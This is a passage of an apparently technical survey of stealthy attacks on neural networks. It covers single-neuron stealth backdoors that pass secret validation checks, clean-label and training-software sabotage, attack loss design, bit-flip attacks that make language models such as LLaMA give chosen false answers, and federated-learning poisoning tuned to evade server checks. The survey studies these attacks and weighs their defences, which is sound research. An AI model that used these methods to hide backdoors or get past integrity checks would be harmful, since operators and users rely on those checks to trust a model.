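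A defender who compares a model's answers with those of a trusted copy has to allow for differences that no attack caused. Chips and software libraries round numbers differently, which can change the answer when two options score almost equally, and a compressed or retrained version of the model will differ on many inputs. Someone who holds both model files can compare them directly, so comparing answers is most useful when the model runs on a remote device or in a provider's cloud. After a poisoning attack there is usually no trusted copy, because the victim's only model was trained on the poisoned data.

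### One neuron and a secret test set

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, asked whether an attacker who can edit a model could get past even an exact check of this kind. In their setting, the owner stores the original model's outputs on a secret validation set of M items, and later verifies that the running model reproduces them. The attacker chooses one trigger input, and the attack succeeds if

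- the output changes by at most ε on every validation item;
- the output changes by at least Δ on the trigger.

The condition on the validation items is the output-distance form of the benign-behaviour term, but it limits the worst case instead of penalising the average. With ε = 0, the owner's check detects nothing.

The attacker cannot minimise anything on a validation set that nobody else can see, and relies on geometry instead. The early layers of a network turn each input into a list of n numbers, its features. The attacker adds one neuron, or overwrites a little-used one, with the output

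D × max(0, w·features − b)

This neuron outputs zero until the features pass a threshold, set by b, in the direction w. D scales its effect on the final output. The attacker picks a random direction, finds an input whose features lie far out in that direction, and sets the threshold just short of it. The added neuron doesn't change the output for validation items that don't pass the threshold. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given item, so few items, if any, pass it.

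Tyukin and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the attacker finds a trigger with exactly the intended features, the chance that the attack fails is at most

M × 1/(2√π) × Γ(n/2)/Γ((n+1)/2) × (1/s) × (1 − s²)^((n−1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and s is a distance slightly inside the threshold, divided by the radius of the region that holds the validation features. For 2,500 validation items, 200 features and s = 0.3, the bound is about 2%. It grows in proportion to M but shrinks exponentially with n. The bound stops guaranteeing the attacker anything at about 126,000 items with 200 features, and at about 2.2 billion with 400. The attack might still work with more items than that, since the bound is a worst case.

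The theorem makes three assumptions about the attacker's position. The attacker can change the model but does not choose the validation set. The attacker knows some radius within which all the validation features lie, although it need not be the smallest. And for the direction that the attacker draws, some real input must exist whose features come close enough to the intended point. This last condition, which Tyukin and colleagues call reachability, is the most demanding, because the bound weakens quickly as the trigger misses its mark. They calculated it for 2,500 items and 200 features, and compared it with a second bound that also assumes that the validation items are random draws without extreme clustering:

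| Error in the trigger's features, relative to their distance from the centre | Guaranteed success, any validation set | Guaranteed success, random validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | None | 88.6% |
| 20% | None | 14.8% |

In a preprint of the same title, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) assumed that the attacker knows an upper limit on the size of the validation set, M. The published version drops this assumption because building the attack does not require M. An attacker still needs an estimate of M to calculate the attack's chance of success.

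Tyukin and colleagues ran small experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they added a neuron in 20 separate attacks, and in 13 of them the neuron stayed at zero on all 1,000 validation images. The layer had 128 features, but only about nine were non-zero for a typical image, so the attacker had far fewer useful dimensions than 128. On MNIST, adding a neuron worked in all 20 attempts and replacing an existing one worked in 17. Replacement relies on neurons that have little effect, and in the CIFAR-10 network, removing any one of 85 of the layer's 128 neurons left the answers on the validation set unchanged.

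Tyukin and colleagues propose four defences:

- replace wide layers with deeper, narrower ones, which lowers n;
- make precise triggers expensive to find, for example by hiding or randomising the gradients that the search uses;
- prune redundant neurons, which leaves the attacker fewer to overwrite;
- compute a hash of the network, a short fingerprint of its contents, while it runs, and compare it with the hash of the trusted original.

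Narrowing and pruning follow most directly from the theory, but they weaken the attacker's guarantee without ruling out an attack. Tyukin and colleagues concede that hiding gradients does not always stop an attacker. A hash does not depend on test inputs, so it detects the altered neuron however little that neuron responds to the validation set. It cannot help if a member of the development team altered the model before anyone recorded the trusted hash. The work also leaves practical questions open. The experiments treated pixels as real numbers, although image files store whole numbers, and the theory does not establish when a network has spare neurons.

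### Clean-accuracy costs in recent attacks

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change labels but not images, such as a dishonest annotator. Relabelling tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) because the trigger has to be something that already occurs in the data. If the annotator relabels cars on dark backgrounds as birds, the model may also classify cars on dark backgrounds in the test set as birds. More wrong labels strengthen the backdoor but usually reduce clean accuracy further. Earlier methods that exceeded a 50% attack success rate often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, on average across six datasets.

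Xu and colleagues used an image generator to look for natural variations that a network learns easily but that have little to do with the class, so the attack needs only a few wrong labels. They report success rates of at least 90% on all six datasets, with clean accuracy falling by no more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could see only 10% of the training data still reached a 90.3% success rate, and clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points. That drop is hard to notice because the standard error is 0.26 points for an accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The success rates assume that the attacker supplies the correct class of each image when adding the trigger. Xu and colleagues did not test the attack with estimated classes.

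A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for one class. On photographs that each carry several labels, an earlier label-only attack lowered mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for such tasks, by about 2 points overall but by about 20 points for the class that the attacker had relabelled. The attack by Xu and colleagues left both scores almost unchanged. But it succeeded less often, at 67.5% against 87.5% on one of the two datasets, so it did not entirely remove the trade-off in the paper's title.

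*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of several attacks by a malicious component in the software that runs training. Hiding a 14-bit record of the training settings in the weights of language models had the smallest side effects. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024 across 57 runs. Its ordinary standard deviation was 0.2 to 1.3 between runs with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the data.

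Another of their attacks made image classifiers mislabel one cluster of similar images at least 95% of the time, and left accuracy on the remaining images nearly unchanged. They divided the data into 40 clusters, so an average cluster holds 2.5% of the images. Mislabelling it can lower overall accuracy by up to 2.5 points, a loss that a test on 50,000 images would detect. Rahaman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that such an attack passes standard checks because overall accuracy is unaffected.

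In their sabotage attack, the lost accuracy is the goal and not a side effect. The attacker wants a model that is slightly worse than it should be, but not so much worse that the owner suspects interference. Rahaman and colleagues ran nine combinations of dataset and network with three seeds each. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with a mean of 1.4. They describe the loss as within natural variation between runs, but a comparison with the clean runs supports this in only two of the nine cases. Five of the nine show the range:

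| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, with standard deviation | Drop | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.6% ± 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.4% ± 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 70.8% ± 0.4 | 2.9 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.8% ± 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |

Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, but a drop of seven or 25 standard deviations is too large to be chance. These figures come from repeated clean runs, but a victim who trains a model once knows neither its normal accuracy nor the usual spread and will probably blame the training settings. Comparing the model's answers with those of a second model would not reliably reveal the attack either, since two clean runs with different seeds also disagree on many individual images. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that the victim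 would need a controlled comparison run, which means training the model again on software the victim has reason to trust.

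## The term for the attacker's goal

The predicted label changes abruptly, so the goal term has to measure how close the classifier is to giving the answer the attacker wants. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores and probabilities both vary smoothly with the input and the weights, so an attacker can build a goal term from either.

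A targeted goal specifies which wrong label the model should give, whereas any wrong label satisfies an untargeted goal. For a targeted goal, the two usual terms are

- cross-entropy: −log(probability of the chosen label);
- margin loss: max(0, highest score among the other labels − score of the chosen label).

For an untargeted goal, the attacker raises the cross-entropy on the correct label, or lowers that label's lead over its closest rival.

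### Stopping once the attack works

The margin loss falls to zero when the chosen label takes the lead, and its gradient is zero from then on. Cross-entropy never reaches zero: with two labels, it is 0.69 when they tie, 0.13 when the chosen label leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. Gradient descent can therefore always lower cross-entropy further by enlarging the change.

The linear classifier discussed earlier shows the cost. Its correct label leads by 2 − 4t after a change of size t, and the attacker minimises t² + c × goal term:

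| c | Best t with the margin loss | Best t with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

At c = 0.5, both goal terms give the smallest successful change, so an attacker who searches for the right c loses little by using cross-entropy. At c = 10, cross-entropy more than doubles the change. Side effects can grow in the same way, as they did when Zhang and colleagues tried goal terms without a floor of zero.

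An attacker who designs the change on one model and uses it against another has a reason to go past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner replace the zero in the margin loss with −κ, so the search stops only when the chosen label leads by κ. In their test on handwritten digits, the share of attacks that carried over to a second model rose steadily until κ reached about 20, where it was close to 100%. Requiring a larger lead makes the change larger. In the linear example, a required lead of 2 doubles t from 0.5 to 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) notes that cross-entropy's gradient fades as the lead grows, and asks whether a goal term that keeps increasing the lead would produce targeted attacks that transfer better.

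### Seven goal functions compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven goal functions on 1,000 instances, with a search for the best c each time. These are their results on handwritten digits for randomly chosen target labels, when they clipped pixel values to the valid range after every step:

| Goal function | Successful attacks | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.11 |
| Margin between probabilities | 74% | 15.06 |
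| The same, smoothed | 74% | 15.84 |
| Shortfall of the chosen label's probability below 0.5 | 71% | 7.60 |
| A rescaled logarithm of that probability | 100% | 3.47 |
| Margin between scores | 100% | 3.41 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.43 |

Carlini and Wagner report that distortion differs by a factor of three between the best and worst functions. The difference is larger in this table, and the averages leave out the failed attacks. Carlini and Wagner also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven functions, but its average distance in the table is only a fifth higher than the best. The three functions that often failed all use probabilities without a logarithm.

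They explain that a fixed c works only if the goal term and the size term stay in balance throughout the search. As an image changes into its altered version, the chosen label's score rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that starts nearly flat. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest successful change. The search starts moving only if c is enormous, but as the gradient grows, the same c makes the goal term overwhelm the size term. For the function based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was a million.

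This explanation fits the probability-based functions better than it fits cross-entropy. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about one in a million when p is one in a million. Taking the logarithm divides that slope by p and leaves 1 − p, so cross-entropy has a slope close to 1 when the target label is unlikely.

### How a poor goal term makes a model look safe

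Cross-entropy has a worse problem when the goal is untargeted. The attacker then raises the loss on the correct label, and the slope is 1 minus that label's probability. If the model is 99.9999% sure of the correct label, the slope is one millionth. Rounding can reduce the computed slope to zero. With two labels and 32-bit numbers, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the correct label's logit leads by about 17.

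Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced this effect by accident. It trained networks whose scores were roughly 100 times larger than usual, and the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. When Carlini and Wagner used the margin between scores instead, they succeeded on every image. The defence raised the average L2 distance of their attack on handwritten digits only from 1.76 to 2.2, so it had mostly disabled the attackers' goal term and added little robustness.

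The choice between the two losses usually changes an attack's success rate by a few percentage points at most. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an exception, in which attacks on one defence succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) attributes such overestimates of robustness to rounding and underflow. On three image datasets, a cross-entropy loss with rescaled scores gave stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy or the margin loss.

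Even with perfect arithmetic, maximizing cross-entropy can also favour a change that leaves the model correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose one change gives three labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, where the first label is correct. The first change has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.73, but only the second makes the model wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a geometric case in which the best change by cross-entropy leaves the predicted label correct, while the best change by margin makes it wrong.

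Testers have not settled on one loss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) used an algorithm to divide 12,000 model queries among several attacks to find the smallest successful changes. For the L∞ norm, the algorithm assigned 3,200 queries to versions of one attack that use cross-entropy and 4,300 to versions that use a margin divided by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. Some of the selected runs aim at a specific wrong label even though any mistake counts, because a fixed target can guide the search to a mistake that an untargeted run misses.

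### What a more demanding goal costs

Causing a specific wrong label requires a larger change than causing any wrong label. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the label with the lowest predicted probability. When they minimised the number of altered pixels instead, the averages were 48, 410 and 5,200.

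The number of inputs that the goal covers has a separate cost, in lost accuracy. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, divide the data into a target group and everything else. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the group, and collateral damage is the rise on the rest. An operator who measures overall accuracy sees

share of the group × target damage + share of the rest × collateral damage

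If the attacker targets one input, the first part is negligible. If the attacker targets a whole class, the first part can be as large as that class's share of the data. If the goal is to ruin every answer, a benign-behaviour term has no other inputs to protect, and the operator sees the full damage.

Jagielski and colleagues focus on groups between these extremes. They sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters and added mislabelled examples of one cluster to the training data, about as many as the cluster already had. In a large network, error rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points on the five worst-hit clusters and by 1.3 points on other images. For a cluster with 1% of the data, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points, with two-thirds of the drop coming from images the attacker did not target. These are the five worst results out of 100, so an attacker who had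 to pick a cluster in advance would probably do less damage to it.

Attackers who alter stored weights face the same choice. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) defines separate goals for redirecting every class, redirecting one class, and redirecting one class while preserving the others. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) narrows the goal to a single sample, on the grounds that misclassifying many samples may not be stealthy enough.

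### A goal that garbles the text

For language models, the obvious goal term can directly contradict the attacker's wish to stay hidden. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its perplexity on a text is

exp(average cross-entropy per token)

A perplexity of 20, for example, corresponds to a cross-entropy of 3.0 and means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Fluent models have low perplexity on ordinary writing.

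Suppose an attacker lowers accuracy by raising the cross-entropy H, and adds a penalty on perplexity to keep the text fluent:

−H + λ × exp(H)

Both terms depend only on H, and their sum is lowest when the perplexity equals 1/λ. The trade-off weight λ therefore sets the perplexity, but no value of λ makes the model both wrong and fluent. The conflict is this strict only when both terms are computed on the same text, so one way to avoid it is to measure the attacker's goal on something else.

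GenBFA, an attack that changes a few stored weights, reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.5 to 550,000. Guessing evenly among the model's tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so its predictions were worse than an even guess. Its answers were strings of symbols and code fragments.

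Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, replace cross-entropy with a penalty on the words that carry the answer. They record the model's original answer to a question and remove function words such as prepositions, pronouns and articles. For a question about the tallest mountain, the remaining words include "Everest", "Himalayas" and "Nepal". The loss is

(sum of the probabilities of these key tokens at all positions)² + perplexity

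The slope of the squared sum shrinks as the key tokens become unlikely, so the term has less effect as the attack nears its goal, much like a margin loss. An objective that raises cross-entropy does not weaken in this way. Leaving out function words also lets the model keep using the words that hold a sentence together.

Removing each term in turn shows what it contributes. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, where naturalness is a score out of 100 from another language model, GPT-4o:

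| Attack | GSM8K accuracy | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Both terms | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Key-token term only | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Perplexity term only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |
| GenBFA | 0% | 0 | 550,000 |

The paper's introduction gives the naturalness score after the attack as 61.1, but its results tables give 63.0. With either score, the text stays far more readable than GenBFA's, clearly because of the perplexity term.

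The evidence that nobody would notice is weaker. Xu and colleagues told the judge to be tolerant and to ignore whether the text was correct or coherent. They gave the sentence "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21" a score of 60 in their instructions, so text that scores 63 could still be nearly nonsense. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, naturalness fell further, from 88.3 to 68.2. Some of the sample answers are plausible errors, such as naming Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain. Others ignore the question. When asked to translate a sentence about booking a flight to Paris, the attacked model wrote that it was 73 years old and had always wanted to fly to France.

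Perplexity on Wikipedia text also tripled, which an operator could measure without reading any answers. The loss has no term for correct answers to other questions, so any accuracy test would expose the attack. It would pass a check for gibberish but few other checks.

### Choosing the false answer

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) narrow the goal to selected questions and choose the false answers in advance. The goal term is the average cross-entropy on the keywords of the false answer, such as "Mount Chimborazo" for a question about the highest mountain. The attack lowers this cross-entropy to make the model predict a particular readable answer, so the goal no longer conflicts with fluency.

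To limit side effects, they score each candidate change to the weights by

relative fall in the goal term − relative fall in accuracy on unrelated questions

For most models, the unrelated questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A change that cuts the goal term by 40% and accuracy by 5% scores 0.35, while one that cuts the goal term by 60% and accuracy by 30% scores only 0.30. The accuracy loss therefore acts as a benign-behaviour term with a fixed trade-off weight of 1.

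The attack produced the chosen false answers on all three models tested, with between 3 and 14 altered bits. Guo and colleagues report no accuracies from before the attack. Xu and colleagues tested the same models unattacked, and their figures come first in each pair:

| Model | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 49% → 56% | 66% → 65% | 75% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 76% | 76% → 81% | 71% → 48% |
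| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65% → 62% | 83% → 65% | 75% → 52% |

Some scores are higher after the attack, so the two groups must have tested the models differently, and small gaps are not meaningful. But every model scored 23 to 39 points lower after the attack on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The two target questions were factual, about the first US president and the highest mountain, so the damage may be greatest on questions that resemble the targets. This is consistent with a comparison within the study, where Qwen3-8B scored 62% on TriviaQA when the attack changed only the answer about the mountain and 48% when it changed both answers.

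The choice of false answer matters too. Guo and colleagues compared answers that Qwen3-8B already considered possible with invented ones:

| False answers | Goal term at the start | Altered bits | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison, Mount Chimborazo | 5.7 | 4 | 81% | 48% |
| Sakiko, Mount Anon | 14.75 | 32 | 60% | 32% |

A goal term of 5.7 corresponds to a typical keyword probability of about 1 in 300, and one of 14.75 to about 1 in 2.5 million. The implausible answers took eight times as many changes and did more damage elsewhere. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found a similar pattern in attacks on training data, where an attack's success is closely related to the difference in loss between the clean model and the model the attacker wants.

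The side-effect score helped much more in some cases than in others. When the attack could alter only the final layer, the DeepSeek model's GSM8K accuracy after the attack was 65% with the score and 38% without it, but the score made no difference for Qwen3-8B and added only two points for LLaMA. When the attack could alter any layer of LLaMA, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero with or without the score. One possible reason is that a model can still pick answers on a multiple-choice exam after losing the ability to write out a calculation, so the exam doesn't measure that damage.

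The study used only two target questions, so it cannot show how side effects grow as an attacker adds more. Guo and colleagues also did not test whether the false answers persist when the question is reworded, which an attacker would need if users ask in their own words.

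## All three terms at work in federated learning and in stored weights

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current weights to the participants. Each participant trains them further on its own data and sends back the change in weights as an update. The server then adds the average of these updates to the shared weights. The server never sees the data or the training behind an update, so a malicious participant can send any numbers they like.

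*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied what one malicious participant can achieve. In the main test, ten participants trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the shared model to label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker, without altering the image.

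### One update among ten

With ten equal participants, the server multiplies each update by 0.1 before adding them up, so an ordinary poisoning attempt has little effect. When Bhagoji and colleagues put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the attacker's training data and sent the resulting update unchanged, the shared model still classified the sandal correctly. The attacker can cancel the averaging by multiplying the update by ten, which Bhagoji and colleagues call boosting. But boosting the whole update also multiplies the part that comes from ordinary training, which harms the shared model.

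They therefore boost only the goal term. The attacker minimises

λ × loss on the chosen wrong label + loss on the attacker's ordinary training data + ρ × ‖update − average honest update of the previous round‖

with λ = 10 and ρ = 0.0001. The second term is the benign-behaviour term and the third is the size term. The size term measures the distance to an honest update and not to zero, because the server expects every participant to change the weights. The attacker cannot see the other updates of the current round. The previous round's average is easier to get: it is the last change in the shared weights, less the attacker's own contribution.

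The gradient of an unsquared L2 distance has length 1 at any distance, so the distance term pulls the update towards the honest average with a constant strength of ρ, which is 0.0001. This small pull determines the outcome only where the other two terms are nearly flat. That fits the reason Bhagoji and colleagues give for including the term, which is that many different sets of model weights have almost the same training loss. The distance term favours those that resemble an honest participant's.

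### Two checks and the terms that answer them

Standard federated learning does not inspect updates. Bhagoji and colleagues add two checks to make the attacker's task harder, and each stealth term in the objective answers one of them:

| Server's check | What the server compares | Matching term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Validation accuracy with only this update added, against accuracy with all the other updates added | Loss on ordinary training data |
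| Distance | Distances from this update to the others, against the distances among the others | Distance to the previous honest average |

Under the distance check, an update can look suspicious for being too close to the others as well as too far from them. Suppose that honest updates lie between 4 and 6 units apart. For each update, the server calculates how far its largest distance to any other update is from 4 and how far its smallest distance is from 6. The larger of these two differences is the update's score, and a higher score is more suspicious. An update whose distances run from 5 to 7 scores 3, while one whose distances run from 1 to 3 scores 5.

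The plain attack, with only the boosted goal term, made the shared model misclassify the sandal within a few rounds. The shared model still reached good accuracy on other images, so an operator who watched only that model would have noticed nothing. The check on individual updates caught the attack every time, because the model with the attacker's update added never came within 10 percentage points of the shared model's accuracy. When the objective included both stealth terms, the server accepted the attacker's update in 10 of 15 rounds.

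That result depends on a generous tolerance of 10 points. All the participants in this test drew their data from the same distribution, so honest updates should have differed little, and a server could probably have set a stricter limit. When participants hold different kinds of data, a strict limit would also reject honest updates.

Bhagoji and colleagues then alternated between minimising the goal term and the stealth terms, taking ten stealth steps for every goal step. The attacker's model stayed close to the shared model in accuracy, and the distances between its update and the others overlapped with those among honest participants' updates. They report that this version evades both checks in almost all rounds. The individual weight changes also resembled honest ones most closely when the objective included the distance term, so the term had an effect despite its small coefficient.

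### What stealth costs the attacker

The alternating attack takes longer to work. These are the shared model's confidences that the sandal is a sneaker:

| Round | Plain | Plain, with estimate | Alternating | Alternating, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

Bhagoji and colleagues write that the alternating attack reaches high confidence from round 2, but in their figures it does so only from round 4. In the columns marked "with estimate", the attacker assumes the honest participants' combined update will be the same as last time, and optimises with that update already added. This recovers most of the lost speed.

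A delay of a round or so matters little to an attacker who takes part in every round. In a larger test with 100 participants, the server picked ten at random each round, so the attacker took part in about one round in ten. The misclassification did not persist through every round in between. Each participant also had less data, so the attacker had fewer samples for the benign-behaviour term.

On a second dataset, where the model predicts income from census records, making the attack stealthier also made it weaker. The plain attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. The alternating attack kept accuracy at 84%, but the model's confidence in the wrong answer reached only about 0.7.

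### Servers that do not average

Some servers replace the average with a rule meant to resist bad updates. Krum is one such rule. It scores each update by adding up the distances to its nearest neighbours, then applies only the update with the lowest score. In 40 rounds with ten participants, Krum chose the alternating attacker 26 times, compared with the roughly four times expected if all participants were equally typical.

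The size term cannot be the reason for this, because Krum chose the plain attacker even more often, 34 times. Geometry may explain these choices. If honest updates scatter in unrelated directions at a distance r from their centre, they lie about 1.4r from one another but only r from the centre, so Krum would choose any update near the centre over all of them. The benign-behaviour term accounted for the difference in outcome. The shared model's accuracy collapsed under the plain attack but stayed good under the alternating attack.

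A server can also take the median of the updates for each weight separately. The plain attack worked against this rule without boosting, with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, but the alternating attack failed. Its stealth terms were meant to pass checks that this server did not run, so they weakened the attack without any benefit.

### How recent work measures stealth

The objective has changed little since 2018. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) writes it as the sum of the main-task loss, a weighted backdoor loss and a weighted penalty that helps the update evade detection. The penalty can limit the update's Euclidean distance from its neighbours or the angle between them. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), other attacks keep each number in the update within a plausible range, or limit its largest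 distance from any honest update. A malicious update therefore does not have to be an outlier.

Measures of stealth vary more. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between malicious and honest updates. Its attack reached 0.87 on CIFAR-10, with an anomaly detection rate of 18.5%. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two updates, not on their length. Multiplying an update by ten leaves its score unchanged, so this measure would not reveal boosting.

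Checks on single updates can also miss a group of attackers. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) considers systems in which participants add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy. Malicious participants can choose noise that looks normal in each update but cancels out in the average. With two attackers, one noise vector is the negative of the other. Two independent noise vectors of length r usually lie about 1.4r apart in a high-dimensional space, but these two lie 2r apart, so the pair stands out when the updates are compared with each other.

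Several papers now report how many honest participants a defence rejects. *FedSurrogate* (2026) finds that three existing defences catch most attackers but have false positive rates above 31%, 48% and 87%. The first, FedGrad, failed against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides its changes in weights that honest participants rarely alter. On two image datasets, FedGrad caught 1% of these attackers and rejected at least 98% of honest participants.

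A moderate average rejection rate can hide much higher rates for some honest participants. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), a detector rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five of the data partitions. Honest participants with unusual data may look like attackers round after round, and an operator who loosens the threshold to accept their updates also makes real attacks harder to detect.

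Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, define stealth by the shared model's accuracy alone. In their test, four organisations train a model to find crimes and other anomalies in surveillance video, and one of them teaches it to ignore anomalies filmed in low light. Accuracy normally varies by 2 to 3 points between rounds, so they call an attack stealthy if the average drop during the attack is below 5 points. They compare continuous poisoning with a sparse attack that poisons intermittently. FedAvg is plain averaging, and FedProx also discourages participants from moving far from the shared weights:

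| Attack | Aggregation | Drop in clean accuracy | Peak share of low-light anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | FedAvg | 1.7 points | 56.7% |
| Continuous | FedAvg | 7.5 points | 77.1% |
| Sparse | FedProx | 1.0 point | 54.2% |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.2 points | 72.6% |

Staying below the threshold lowers the sparse attack's success by about 20 points. The last column would be above zero even without an attack, since an honest model also misses some anomalies in the dark. The definition also does not include a check on individual updates. By that definition, the plain attack on the sandal would probably count as stealthy too, although a server that tested each update would have caught it in every round.

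### Protecting other inputs in a finished model

When an attacker edits a finished model, no averaging dilutes the change, but no honest participants repair its side effects either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, measured how much the benign-behaviour term helps in this setting. Their attack changes a classifier's weights so that selected images get wrong labels of the attacker's choice while a second set of images keep their correct labels. The objective uses a margin loss for both requirements and the L0 or L2 norm of the weight change as the size term.

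They varied the number of protected images and measured accuracy on the whole test set. With 16 target images, the results were:

| Protected images | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 84 | 65.2% | 31.5% |
| 184 | 92.6% | 35.4% |
| 484 | 95.9% | 73.2% |
| 984 | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| No attack | 99.5% | 79.5% |

Here the attacker's samples determine whether the model is ruined or ends up 3 points worse than before. The table makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the attack could not reliably redirect more than about ten images at once. With a single target and 999 protected images, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

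With one target and nine protected images, the L0 version changed 1,026 parameters of the last layer, and the change had an L2 norm of 863. As expected, the L2 version changed more parameters (1,431), but with a smaller L2 norm (393).

Neither figure is necessarily the smallest possible, because even with a size term in the objective, the search may return a much larger change than needed. For a single target with no protected images, the L0 attack changed 222 parameters in the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues let it change only that layer's biases, the constants added to each label's score, two changes were enough, so the first search had missed a solution about a hundred times smaller. In some MNIST runs, the number of changes also fell as the number of protected images grew. Zhao and colleagues explain that the altered model then has to stay closer to the original. But an extra constraint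 can never lower the true minimum, so the drop more likely reflects the search algorithm.

### At most k flipped bits

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* applies the same idea to models that store each weight as a few bits. Its attack, TA-LBF, is designed to make the model misclassify one unaltered image. In an 8-bit model, each weight is an integer from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step size. The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how far the weights move, because flipping the lowest bit changes the integer by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128, for example from 3 to −125.

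TA-LBF minimises

goal term + λ × cross-entropy on correctly labelled samples

with at most k flipped bits. The flip limit is a budget, and λ sets the weight of the benign-behaviour term. The goal term is

max(0, m + δ − score of the chosen label) + max(0, score of the correct label − m + δ)

where m is the highest score that the unaltered model gives to any label except the correct one, and δ is a safety margin. Suppose the correct label scores 12, the best of the others scores 8 and the chosen label scores 2. With δ = 3, the goal term starts at 9 + 7 = 16. It reaches zero when the chosen label's score has risen to 11 and the correct label's has fallen to 5.

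The attack alters only the last-layer weights that feed these two labels. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 1,024 such weights, stored in 8,192 bits. On ImageNet, the scores of the other 998 labels don't change for any image, so the restriction prevents many side effects even without the benign-behaviour term.

### The comparison table as an informal test

The TA-LBF experiments include several other attacks that lack one part of the objective or handle it differently. These are the results for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, averaged over attacks on 1,000 images:

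| Attack | Flipped bits | Success rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 277,424 | 100% | 59.33% |
| Fault sneaking | 441 | 99.7% | 69.27% |
| T-BFA | 24.6 | 79.3% | 68.71% |
| Gradient descent attack | 18.5 | 100% | 69.26% |
| TA-LBF | 7.37 | 100% | 69.41% |

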